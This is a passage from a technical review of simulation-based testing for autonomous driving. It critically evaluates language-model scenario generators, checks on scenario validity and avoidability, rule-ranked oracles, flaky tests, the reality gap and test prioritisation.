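This gives 42.4 for ChatScene in setup A, almost exactly the reported value. It gives 155 for Teach-to-Crash in setup A and 141 in setup B, reasonably close to the reported 128 and 145. It gives about 91 for PAFOT in both setups, roughly half the reported rates and not far from the 103 in PAFOT's own study. Ghazal and colleagues suggest that a few PAFOT runs found a region of almost instant crashes. But that would also have shortened the average time until the crash in those runs, and this average varied little. Their study may instead have counted simulated time differently for PAFOT. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the discovery rates are poor evidence that PAFOT finds crashes faster.

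### How different the crashes were

The novelty score compares scenarios entry by entry. Each scenario has twelve entries, one for each car at each of the six steps, and each entry gives the car's cell and its speed rounded down to the nearest ten. The distance between two scenarios is one minus the fraction of their distinct entries that they share. Two scenarios that share nine entries have fifteen distinct entries between them, so their distance is 1 − 9 ÷ 15 = 0.4.

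By this measure, two typical Teach-to-Crash scenarios share seven or eight of their twelve entries, and two typical PAFOT scenarios share nine or ten. PAFOT's low score is unsurprising, since a genetic algorithm makes new scenarios by copying most of an old one. The study did not include a search method designed for variety, such as BehAVExplor or DoFuzz, so it doesn't show how Teach-to-Crash compares with the strongest competitors on variety.

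It also has no random baseline, and random scenarios would easily score higher on novelty. Two scenarios with randomly chosen cells and speeds would rarely share an entry, so the distance between them would be about 0.99. High novelty is therefore useful only with a high hit rate, which Teach-to-Crash has.

The count of distinct crashes is even weaker evidence. Two crash scenarios count as distinct if any of their twelve entries differ, so changing one car's speed from 29 to 30 miles per hour in a single step creates a new one. Teach-to-Crash produced about 408 crashes per run, of which 404 were distinct by this standard, but most of them might have had the same cause, such as the autopilot's short following distance.

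### Whether the Teacher helps

The study's ablation, a comparison meant to isolate the contribution of one component, divides the scenarios into those written with the Teacher's guidance and those written without it:

| Setup | Guidance | Scenarios | Crashes | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1,000 | 929 | 92.58% |
| A | From the Teacher | 3,493 | 3,164 | 90.78% |
| B | None | 470 | 432 | 91.83% |
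| B | From the Teacher | 4,028 | 3,638 | 90.34% |

Ghazal and colleagues emphasise that guided scenarios account for over 77% of all crashes. But in setup A they also account for 78% of all scenarios, so guided scenarios crashed no more often than the rest. The study also lists separate discovery rates of 29.37 crashes per hour without guidance and 98.31 with it. These are two parts of the overall rate of 127.68, and the second is larger mainly because there were more guided scenarios.

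The comparison doesn't show that the Teacher is useless, either. The system requests guidance only after a batch that counts as stalled, so the unguided batches mostly follow good ones. Guidance might have stopped some searches from getting worse, and the hit rates would still look much the same. To find out, researchers would have to compare these results with whole runs of the Student alone. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not establish a causal effect. They also did not test one model doing both jobs or the stronger model working alone.

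The study also does not isolate the effect of feedback. Even the unguided Student receives the last ten results in its prompt, and ChatScene not only lacks feedback but also uses a different scenario format from Teach-to-Crash. Running the Student with an empty history would separate the effect of feedback from that of the format. The format may account for a large part of the 91% hit rate, because its grid places cars so close to the ego vehicle. All of these results come from one map, with two other cars and no tests of junctions.

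### Other ways to use the results

Teach-to-Crash uses its language models on every batch. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to improve a short program that can then run without the model. The program decides which cars in a recorded traffic scene should attack the ego vehicle. A traffic prediction model supplies plausible paths for those cars, and the system picks the paths most likely to cause a collision.

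Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, writes the first version of the program. The MetaDrive simulator runs the attacks and records how many succeed. The model then uses this result to comment on the program and rewrite it. This cycle repeats eight times, with up to eleven candidate programs per round. Once the success rate is high, the model is prompted to try small changes first, because large rewrites can undo earlier progress.

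Mei and colleagues tested the final program against a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, using scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. With one attacker, the program caused a crash in 45.0% of scenes, compared with 37.9% for choosing the car with the shortest time-to-collision and 22.1% for choosing at random. The program's advantage shrank as the number of attackers grew, and with five attackers the best hand-written rule did equally well, at 54.8%. The percentages imply about 480 test scenes out of 485 in total, so the test probably included scenes that the search had used to tune the program.

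Training on the attacks also reduced crashes. A policy trained on recordings and two-attacker scenarios crashed in 8.81% of ordinary test scenes, compared with 22.61% for one trained on recordings alone.

A language model can also supply only the starting points for the search. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn a traffic law into a description of the moment of violation and another to convert that description into conditions for a first set of scenarios. An evolutionary fuzzer then searches from these scenarios, grouping laws that concern the same place on the road, such as the rules on yellow and red lights at a stop line, so that progress on one can help with another. In tests of Baidu's Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, the system triggered violations of all ten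 laws, taking 5.1 minutes each on average. VioHawk, the best earlier method, triggered nine and averaged 9.0 minutes. *SAFLITE* (2024) also combines a language model with fuzzing, using it to help existing drone fuzzers choose their next inputs.

Most of these systems receive only a few numbers as feedback. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too little, because very different faults can produce the same score. One collision may happen because the driving software noticed a car too late, another because it was reacting to the road surface instead. The system therefore examines which parts of the camera image influenced each decision, how certain the software was and how steadily it steered. A vision-language model diagnoses the weakness from this evidence, and a language model writes scenarios that target it. This requires access to the driving software's internals,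 whereas Teach-to-Crash needs only the outcome of each run.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a failure that a fuzzer has already found. A language model explains the cause and proposes related scenarios, which the system runs on Autoware in CARLA. The system then grades each result as preserving the original failure, partly preserving it, or showing something else. Such grading would help with the 404 "distinct" crashes of Teach-to-Crash, though it still needs some manual assessment.

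Simulator results can also be used to improve the driving software directly. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate, select and edit scenarios, run them on a motion planner, explain the results and adjust the planner's settings. With Qwen3.6-plus, a commercial model, the system completed the full chain of steps for 165 of 200 requests. The surrounding vehicles follow fixed paths and do not react to the ego vehicle, and the study leaves a closed-loop search for failures to future work.

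On 400 scenarios, the adjusted settings raised the success rate of Frenetix, an open-source planner, from 50.4% with the default settings to 70.2%, and cut collisions from 19.0% to 8.4%. However, feedback may have contributed little to this improvement. The researchers repeated the adjustment 15 times, with batches of 50 to 400 scenarios, and the model returned identical settings every time.

### Counting the cost of the model calls

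A fair comparison would give each method the same total budget of time or money, including the language model calls. A literature search found no study that compares language-model search with random or genetic search this way. Studies usually compare hit rates or numbers of simulations. Liu and colleagues report the minutes needed to trigger a violation, which is closer to a fair comparison, but that time may not include the model calls that prepared the scenarios.

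Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues come nearest by reporting both the number of simulations and the time. Each step with GPT-5 mini took 81.8 seconds on the transmission model. The language model accounted for almost all of that time, since a step with a smaller model took 4.4 seconds in total. For the requirement about engine speed described earlier, GPT-5 mini needed 3.3 simulations, or about four and a half minutes. Random sampling needed 74.4 simulations, so it would finish sooner if each simulation took less than about 3.5 seconds. With a driving simulator that takes 30 seconds per run, random sampling would need 37 minutes and the language model about six. The researchers say that fewer simulations do not necessarily save time or money, and they recommend their method mainly for slow simulators.

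Teach-to-Crash uses the same two models but does not report how long its calls took, so we can use the same timings to estimate roughly how much they slowed the search. A run in setup A involved 45 calls to the Student and about 35 to the Teacher. At 11 and 82 seconds per call respectively, they would add almost an hour to 3.2 hours of simulated driving. If the simulator runs in real time, the discovery rate falls from 128 crashes per hour to about 99, close to the 103 that PAFOT achieved in its own study on the same map. The Student may need more than 11 seconds to write ten scenarios at once, which would lower the rate further. If the simulator runs slower than real time, the model calls would take up a smaller share of the run.

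The search time for LLM-attacker is easier to judge because Mei and colleagues report it. The search took 4.42 hours on average on a single desktop graphics card, including 2.10 hours for the language model. The finished program needs no further calls to the model, so the search time per scene becomes negligible over thousands of scenes. But the hand-written rules in the comparison had no tuning time. Four hours of random adjustments to their weights might have closed some of the seven-point gap.

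PlannerForge's language model added or removed vehicles in 200 scenarios, using about 21,700 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and 63 seconds per edit. The edits produced 58 new collisions, which works out to about 75,000 tokens and three and a half minutes per collision. An earlier language-model tool, From Words to Collisions, used about 220,000 tokens per valid new collision. The PlannerForge study did not test adding and removing vehicles at random, which would use no tokens.

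## Checking that a generated scenario is valid and safe to use

A simulated crash is evidence about the system under test only if the scenario could happen, matches its source and gives the ego vehicle a way to avoid the crash. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who work on testing autonomous driving systems, 59% of them at research institutes. Of the responses about using language models, 76.19% cited inaccurate scenarios that broke the laws of physics or contradicted themselves. In one example, a car accelerates instantly from 0 to 100 mph. In another, the text describes a car as stopped at a junction but still moving forward.

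That percentage almost certainly comes from far fewer than 100 people. The survey gives no denominator, but the figure matches 16 out of 21, and 21 respondents had used language models to test modular driving systems. Researchers made up 81.25% of those who complained, which would be 13 of the 16, leaving about three people from industry. The percentage is also the share of respondents who complained, not the share of scenarios that are faulty.

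### One flawed draft

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, before anyone pays for a simulation. Suppose a crash report describes a van on a three-lane motorway that moved out of the right-hand lane in front of a car and braked hard, so that the car hit it from behind. A lorry was driving steadily further ahead in the right-hand lane. A language model turns this into the following draft, with distances measured from the ego's front bumper to the other vehicle's rear bumper:

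```
road:   motorway, three lanes, traffic drives on the right
ego:    middle lane, 60 mph
van:    left lane, 20 m ahead of ego, 60 mph
        at 4 s moves to middle lane in 0.5 s, then brakes to a stop
lorry:  left lane, 23 m ahead of ego, speed "steady"
```

The first check compares the draft with a *schema*, which lists the required fields and the type and range of each. It rejects the lorry's speed because "steady" is not a number, and the model replaces it with 60 mph. A schema cannot catch a wrong value that has the right type and is within the allowed range. If the model had written the ego's speed in metres per second, as 26.8, the draft would have passed and the ego would have driven along a motorway at 26.8 mph.

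Automatic repairs can also change what a scenario tests. Teach-to-Crash's checking program, for example, lowers any speed above 60 mph to 60. A car meant to overtake a 60 mph ego vehicle at 75 mph would then only match its speed. When the program discards a scenario, neither language model receives the reason, so the same mistake can recur.

The next check is for vehicles that overlap at the start. If the van is five metres long, it occupies the road from 20 to 25 metres ahead of the ego, but the lorry begins at 23 metres. A program can find this overlap by comparing the vehicles' outlines. Without the check, a simulator may fail to create one of the vehicles. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians were actually placed, so the lorry could be missing from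 the test without anyone noticing. Testers should count the actors once the run begins. Here, the model fixes the overlap by moving the lorry to 60 metres ahead of the ego.

This check covers only one instant, and vehicles can still run into each other later. Teach-to-Crash specifies that its two cars should head for different cells but never checks that they do, so they can collide on the way to the same cell. Only the ego vehicle has a collision sensor, so the system would not detect this. If the ego then ran into the wreck, the search would count it as a success. Comparing the two cell numbers at each of the six steps would take a line or two of code, but it would not catch cars that touch while moving between different cells. Detecting those collisions would require sensors on the two cars as well.

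The third check applies physical limits. To move 3.5 metres sideways, the van has to speed up sideways for half of the manoeuvre and slow down for the other half, which requires a sideways acceleration of

4 × distance ÷ time² = 4 × 3.5 ÷ 0.5² = 56 metres per second squared

Tyres on a dry road can provide about 8 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Lengthening the lane change to two seconds reduces the required acceleration to 3.5 m/s², so the model makes that change. The limits depend on the road surface. In one scenario from Cai and colleagues, a car was supposed to lose control on a wet road, but the loss of control looked unrealistic because the file left out the road's friction.

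Checking a scenario against traffic law is harder to automate, because surrounding traffic often has to break the law to create the danger. The van's cut-in is probably illegal, but deleting it would remove the test. The program should flag violations, and whether to keep them should be decided by comparing the scenario with its source. In this draft, the program flags the lorry because several European countries ban lorries from the fastest lane of a three-lane motorway. The obvious repair is to move the lorry to the right-hand lane.

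The lorry is now in a legal lane, but the draft is still wrong because the van cuts in from the left, while in the crash report it came from the right. This error can only be found by comparing the draft with the report. A second program or a person can list the facts in the scenario and check them against the report, although a vague report can be read in several ways. If a language model also invented the report, there is no independent source to compare with.

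### Whether anyone could have avoided the crash

The corrected scenario can run, and suppose the ego hits the van. Testers then need to know whether a competent controller could have prevented the collision. Ghazal and colleagues look at the last two seconds before impact and label a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego had at least five metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance is

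v² ÷ (2a) + 1.5 metres, with a = 6.5 metres per second squared

At 60 mph, or 26.8 metres per second, this gives 26.8² ÷ 13 + 1.5, or about 57 metres.

The van example shows that the test can be too strict. Suppose both vehicles brake at 6.5 metres per second squared. With a gap of 20 metres and equal speeds, the ego avoids contact if it starts braking within 20 ÷ 26.8 = 0.75 seconds of the van. That is quick for a person but reasonable for software. If the ego never brakes, it hits the van after about 2.5 seconds, and for the last two seconds the gap is under 20 metres, far short of 57. If another car blocks the right side, the empty left lane has only about 4.4 metres of space. The test therefore labels the collision unavoidable, because the formula treats the van as already stationary.

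The test can also be too lenient. Suppose instead that the van enters the lane at 15 mph, 20 metres ahead of the ego. They collide one second later, and even if the ego braked instantly, it would have to decelerate at more than 10 metres per second squared to avoid the collision. But the ego's lane was empty two seconds before impact, so if "clear distance" refers to that lane, the test labels the collision avoidable.

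With CARLA's autopilot driving the ego vehicle, the share of collisions labelled avoidable varied widely:

| Method | Setup A (target speed 60 mph) | Setup B (about 48 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.80% | 80.27% |
| PAFOT | 30.91% | 30.80% |
| ChatScene | 23.56% | 78.65% |

Part of the jump for Teach-to-Crash may come from the two-second window. If an ego vehicle drives at a constant 60 mph into a stationary car, with no room to swerve, it is 54 metres away two seconds before impact but needs 57 metres to stop. At 48 mph, it is 43 metres away and needs only 37. The same mistake therefore counts as unavoidable at 60 mph but avoidable at 48 mph. The window can't explain the whole jump, because PAFOT's share hardly changed.

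Teach-to-Crash's nine-point lead over PAFOT in setup A could also be chance, because its share had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across ten runs. Teach-to-Crash was also prompted to produce avoidable collisions and received the avoidability label in its feedback, whereas PAFOT's genetic algorithm and ChatScene had no such target. When TransFuser, a learned driving system, replaced the autopilot in setup A, the share rose to 84.06%, so the label evidently depends on how the ego vehicle drives as well as on the scenario.

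Ghazal and colleagues call the measure weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault. They chose its four thresholds themselves rather than taking them from a validated standard, and the test shows only that some generic controller had room or time to avoid the crash. Reachability analysis is a stronger method. It computes all the positions the ego could still have reached and checks whether any of them was safe. Still, even this rough test filters out many crashes. In setup A, 91% of Teach-to-Crash's scenarios ended in a crash, but only about 37% ended in a crash that the test labels avoidable.

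### Verdicts when traffic rules conflict

A test oracle that treats every rule violation as a failure would fail the ego vehicle for swerving out of its lane to avoid the van. Such an oracle would also give a tester little information, as results from the February 2026 benchmark *ScenicRules* show. The benchmark contains 19 rules, covering matters from collisions to passenger comfort. In searches for violations by a simple rule-based planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, between 77% and 99% of runs in each group of scenarios broke at least one rule.

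The benchmark therefore ranks the rules. Each rule's weight is 2 raised to the number of rules below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it broke. When the rules are in strict order, breaking one always adds more to the error value than breaking all the lower-ranked rules together. For example, if the rules are avoiding collisions, obeying red lights and driving smoothly, in that order, their weights are 4, 2 and 1. An ego vehicle that jerks forward through a red light to escape a runaway truck has an error value of 2 + 1 = 3. If it waits and the truck hits it, the error value is 4.

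Nineteen rules can be ordered in too many ways to compare one by one, so the developers sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by rules about the road, such as staying on the correct side. An engineer can change the order for a particular situation, for example by ranking progress above staying on the correct side for an ambulance on duty.

The developers tested whether the ranking matches human judgement on a public dataset of 92 scenarios in which people had compared pairs of possible trajectories. The rules picked the same trajectory as the human majority in 80.9% of comparisons. The median annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so the rules came close to a typical individual. A machine-learning method trained on the same dataset reached 82.3%, but it produces no readable reason for its choices.

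In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the ego vehicle. The default ranking favours a lane change to gain distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Adjusting the order of the groups for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. That gain may be partly an artefact, because the study appears to have tuned and scored the rankings on the same judgements.

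Small changes in a rule's wording also matter. The rule about the correct side of the road normally requires the whole car to stay on that side. When the developers required only the car's centre to stay there, agreement with people fell only from 81% to 79%, but the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons and the deciding rule changed in 171. Testers who use failures to guide repairs need to know which rule decided a verdict, and an overall agreement rate does not show how easily the deciding rule can change.

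### Realism in the eyes of people and models

A scenario can pass all the checks described so far and still contain unrealistic traffic. Cai and colleagues had people rate 23 of their 368 scenarios, and the average score for sensible driving was high, at 0.95. The raters' consistency was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. Some raters marked down vehicles that did not react to others, although the scenario files could not express such reactions. Because the sample was small, up to 12% of the full set could be faulty even if none of the 23 were.

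A language model could rate thousands of scenarios for realism, but no study appears to have measured how well such ratings agree with human ones. *Reality Bites* (2024) instead tested the stability of verdicts from GPT-3.5, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. GPT-3.5 did best, and the type of road and the weather affected the results. All 64 original scenarios were realistic, so a model that always answered "realistic" would have scored very well. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (2025) presents a tool that automates this kind of test by altering scenarios and repeating each prompt. The tool can detect unstable verdicts, but stable verdicts may still be wrong.

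The closest measured agreement between a model and people is on written reasoning about driving. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and human annotators judged whether each of 200 texts had reached the right direction and speed. They agreed on 92% of the texts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (this measure discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). This is strong agreement, but the annotators could check the texts against a recorded trajectory, and there is no such reference for realism. Only one person judged each text, so the study didn't measure how often two people would agree. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) is more relevant because its criteria included physical plausibility. It concluded that the model GLM-4.7 reliably approximated three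 experts' scores, but those scores were for answers to questions about traffic, not for scenarios.

Different judges can also give very different absolute figures. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), a system that edits driving scenes on request, used three models to judge the collision rate in its output. The rate was 0.58% according to GPT-4o, 1.98% according to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.16% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a twelvefold range. All three judges still ranked three editing systems in the same order on collisions. Model judges may therefore be good enough to compare two generators, but a claim such as "98% of our scenarios are realistic" means little unless the judge has been calibrated against human ratings.

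People are also an imperfect reference. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tested more than 25 models on questions about recorded driving, and the four model families averaged between 49% and 53% accuracy. Human accuracy peaked at 65% with animations and at 56% with collages of the same scenes. A fair test of a realism judge would show animated scenes to several people and include some deliberately broken ones, such as the van's half-second lane change.

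### Running generated code

Some generated scenarios are programs. Scenic scripts can contain ordinary Python, and the solver-based system from Waabi has GPT-5 write Python directly. Such code could delete files, run forever or overwrite the results. Checking the simulated traffic does not prevent this, so the code must be isolated before it is first compiled or run. The usual precaution is a sealed environment with no network access, read-only maps and limits on time and memory. The oracle should run outside this environment so that the generated code cannot alter the verdict. Formats that hold only data, like Teach-to-Crash's lists of speeds and cells, avoid most of this risk.

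Human review is still necessary for judgements that no program makes well. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes a hazard analysis that ChatGPT wrote for a rescue drone, which still needed human validation, and work at Volvo Cars that also needed expert checks. Reviewing every scenario is impractical, since the roughly 9,000 in the Teach-to-Crash experiments would take 75 hours at 30 seconds each. Reviewers can instead check each template carefully, then a random sample of its concrete scenarios and every failure that engineers intend to act on.

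### The same scenario, run ten times

Engineers should also check whether a failure recurs before acting on it. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 CARLA scenarios ten times with TransFuser++, a learned driving system, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They called a scenario *flaky* if the number of violations of any safety requirement changed between runs. Ninety-six of the 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of these produced three or more different outcomes.

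A motorway cut-in was one of the scenarios that varied most between runs. In one run, the other car got ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in, and the severe crash ended the test. In another, the other car cut in while still behind, and the ego vehicle recovered from a milder collision and finished its route. Collisions with vehicles were among the least repeatable results in CARLA, while counts of red-light violations hardly varied.

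In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The CARLA tests used a different driving system and different scenarios, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Nearly all the CARLA runs began to diverge within the first few observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scene. An earlier study, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, so the rate varies greatly with the setup.

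A fixed time step does not prevent a scenario from giving different results on repeated runs. Teach-to-Crash used CARLA with a step of 0.05 seconds to make the physics repeatable, and Osikowicz and colleagues used the same step in a newer version of CARLA. The system under test can also add randomness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes lift-control software that could make different decisions on identical inputs even though its simulator was deterministic.

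If a scenario causes a crash in 30% of runs, a single run misses the problem 70% of the time, while ten runs miss it only about 3% of the time. Repeating every scenario ten times would take ten times as much computation, so testers might repeat only failures and near misses, and should then report the share of runs that failed. Another option is to run the scenario in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that prioritizes tests on which both simulators agree. Agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one simulator caused the result, but two simulators can share the same simplification.

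### From the simulator to a real vehicle

A repeatable failure may still exist only in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two kinds of simulator error. A simulator that makes driving easier than it really is hides real failures and creates false confidence. False alarms occur when the simulator makes driving too hard or is wrong in some other way, and engineers then waste time on faults that the real vehicle does not have.

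One review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Most of the studies try to narrow the gap, for example with better sensor models, but only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both what the sensors detect and how the vehicle then behaves. More realistic camera images alone do not show that a car that fails in simulation would also fail on the road.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four ways of testing a small vehicle with a camera and lidar on indoor courses: pure simulation, a real vehicle linked to a virtual environment, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real tests. Under some conditions, failures in one arrangement did not carry over to another. The results apply to a small vehicle indoors, and according to the later review, physical tests at reduced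 scale do not establish what a full-size car would do.

Whether a simulated failure is likely to transfer to the real world depends on what the test examines. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning and control but unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are costly to reproduce. A failure to brake for the van is more credible if the software had detected the van correctly than if it stopped detecting the van in a rendered shadow.

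Before staging the scenario on a test track, engineers have to recheck everything the simulator supplied, including surface grip, the vehicles' actual braking and track length. A simulated scenario should give the ego vehicle a chance to prevent the crash, but on a track people must be safe even if the ego does nothing. The van scenario doesn't meet that requirement with two real vehicles, because the ego has only 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a safety driver who waits to see whether the software reacts will have used up that time.

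The van therefore has to be either a soft dummy on a moving platform or a virtual van present only in the data sent to the ego's software. The first runs should also be much slower. A virtual van removes the danger of impact, but its sensor data is synthetic again, so the test can show how the real brakes respond but not whether the real cameras would have detected the van.

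## Deciding which scenarios to run first

Generating a scenario now takes far less time than simulating it. Once a template's constraints exist, a solver that needs a hundredth of a second per scenario, as Z3 did in the Waabi system, can generate 10,000 concrete scenarios in under two minutes. One computer needs about 83 hours to simulate them at 30 seconds each. A developer who changes the braking software at noon and wants an answer by four o'clock can run only 480 of them. If only the 6,000th scenario in the queue exposes a new fault, the developer will wait 50 hours to see it.

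Engineers face this problem in *regression testing*, when they repeat old tests on new software to check that nothing has broken. *Prioritisation* runs the tests most likely to fail first. *Minimisation* removes tests that nearly duplicate others. *Selection* keeps only the tests that a particular software change could affect. Suppose a suite contains 200 similar motorway cut-ins, and a developer changes the code that reads traffic lights. Prioritisation would run the cut-ins last, minimisation would keep perhaps five of them whatever the change, and selection would skip all 200.

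A bad order only delays a failure if the team eventually runs everything. A test that minimisation or selection wrongly removes can't find anything.

### Scoring an order

The standard score for an order is the *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD. For n tests and m faults, it is

APFD = 1 − (sum of first-detection positions) ÷ (n × m) + 1 ÷ (2n)

A fault's first-detection position is the place in the queue of the first test that reveals it. If ten tests reveal three faults, at positions 1, 3 and 5, the score is

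1 − (1 + 3 + 5) ÷ (10 × 3) + 1 ÷ 20 = 1 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.75

If the same faults appear at positions 6, 8 and 10, the sum is 24 and the score drops to 0.25. A random order averages 0.5 when each fault shows up in only one test.

Even a perfect order has an APFD below 1. With one test per fault, the maximum for m faults in n tests is 1 − m ÷ (2n), which is 0.85 for three faults in ten tests and 0.81 if 38% of the tests fail. Scores from suites with different failure rates are therefore hard to compare. APFD also gives a ten-second test the same weight as a ten-minute test, so some studies add a version that uses accumulated simulation time instead of position.

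### Signals for ranking

| Signal | What it measures | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | Chance that the system under test fails | Predictor trained on earlier results |
| Distance from tests already run | How much a scenario differs from them | Formula based on road shape, speeds or positions |
| Past failures | How often the test failed on earlier versions | Test log and a counting rule |
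| Links to changed code | Whether the change could affect the scenario | Dependency graph or text matching |
| Simulation cost | Expected running time | Earlier runs |

None of these signals requires a language model, but one could help with two of them. It could estimate the risk of a new scenario from its description when no results exist to train a predictor. It could also use a developer's note about a change to pick out the scenarios the change might affect.

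Testers often combine signals. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses speed, throttle and weather to calculate diversity and collision probability. Another sensible rule is to divide each scenario's chance of failure by its simulation time. A scenario with a 10% chance of failure that takes 15 seconds yields 0.4 expected failures per minute of simulation. One with a 20% chance that takes a minute yields 0.2, so the shorter scenario should run first.

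### Measured gains on simulated roads

Most of the numbers come from simple tests in which a car has to stay in its lane on a winding road. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2021) presents SDC-Prioritizer, a program that ranks such roads for the BeamNG simulator. It describes each road by features that can be computed without simulation, such as its length and number of left turns. A genetic algorithm then looks for an order in which the early roads are varied and quick to simulate.

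This order reduced the time needed to find failures by 25.5% on average compared with a random order. It was only 3% better than a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the road least like those already chosen. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from varying the roads rather than from the more elaborate search.

Trained predictors of risk have produced larger gains. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which five tools picked roads from SensoDat, a dataset of 32,580 road tests with known results. The organisers called this task "selection", although it involved no software change and the tools only had to pick likely failures. The best tool, ITS4SDC, averaged 80% failures among its picks, compared with 38% for random picks. That is roughly 55 failures in 68 tests, compared with about 33 in 88 for the random picker.

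The 2026 contest moved to ranking whole suites of 10 to 200 tests. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neural network called RoadFury achieved an average APFD of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for random order. It reached its first failure after 52 seconds of simulated driving, compared with 146 seconds for random order. If about 38% of the tests failed, as in the 2025 random picks, 0.80 is almost the maximum. The high score may partly reflect training on the same roads that the tool later ranked, because SensoDat was already public.

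Another entrant, described in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026), predicts each road's chance of failure from its curvature, angles and length. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.79 for the tool. That average can mislead because it leaves out the 35,659 of 41,600 suites for which the tool produced no valid order. If a team ran the tests in those suites in random order, the overall average would be about 0.54.

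*Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ali, Stocco and colleagues, 2026) removes near-duplicate roads before ranking. The method cuts roads into straights, left-hand bends and right-hand bends. It compares these segments by shape and by how the car drove them in an earlier run, including how much the steering varied and how far the car strayed from the centre line. It groups similar segments and picks a small set of roads that covers every group.

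The researchers tested two lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, in the Udacity simulator. The reduced suites had 89% fewer tests but kept 79% of the roads on which the car had failed. Removing the same number of tests at random would have kept about 11% of those roads. The missing 21% of failure roads may repeat faults that the reduced suites still reveal, or they may include the only examples of a different fault. A software update adds another risk, because two roads that the old version drove in the same way may cause different problems for the new one.

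Ali and colleagues also report an APFD of 0.9 for their order and 0.2 for a random one. A random order should average about 0.5, so this comparison is less convincing than the reduction figures.

All these methods rank or remove roads, so their results may not carry over to scenarios with traffic. The danger of a cut-in depends on how two vehicles move relative to each other, which the shape of the road doesn't reveal.

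### What robot developers can borrow

*Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025) reviews 122 papers relevant to robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for connecting a robot's software modules. Of these, 65 cover prioritisation, 43 selection and 29 minimisation, with some papers covering more than one. Jiang, Sun and Zheng classified 88 of the papers as traditional software testing and included them because their methods might transfer to robots. The review is therefore mainly a list of ideas to try, with much less evidence that they work on robots.

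Methods based on past failures look fairly easy to transfer. One, COLEMAN, updates a test's value after every run and balances tests that have often failed against tests with little run history. Without that balance, newly generated scenarios could stay at the back of the queue because they have no record of failures. Another method, REMAP, changes the order while the tests are running.

It is harder to choose a robot's tests by tracing which code changed. In ordinary software, a tool can find the tests that call a changed function and skip the rest. Jiang and colleagues cite uRTS, which tracks changes to both code and settings. On five open-source projects, it made testing 3.64 times faster than running every test. In a robot, a small change can affect perception, planning and control. If a developer retrains the camera network, nearly every test that uses the camera depends on the change,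 so the tool can skip very few of them.

The review describes STRaP, a method designed for driving that turns recorded drives into lists of features, such as pedestrians, vehicle behaviour and traffic lights. It splits a recording where those features change and prioritises segments with many features or rare ones. Because these rules are explicit, a tester can see why a segment ranks highly.

For future research, Jiang and colleagues also propose using large general-purpose AI models to interpret what tests mean and neurosymbolic methods to detect very small violations. These proposals are separate from the measured results in the papers they review.

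### Language models as rankers

A literature search found no experiments that compare a language model's ranking of driving or robot tests with a baseline. There is thus much less evidence for using language models to prioritise scenarios than for using them to generate scenarios. *From Words to Collisions* (2025) uses a language model to evaluate safety-critical driving scenarios, and a tester could use such evaluations to rank them. The four entrants in the 2026 ICST contest relied on predictors trained on road geometry.

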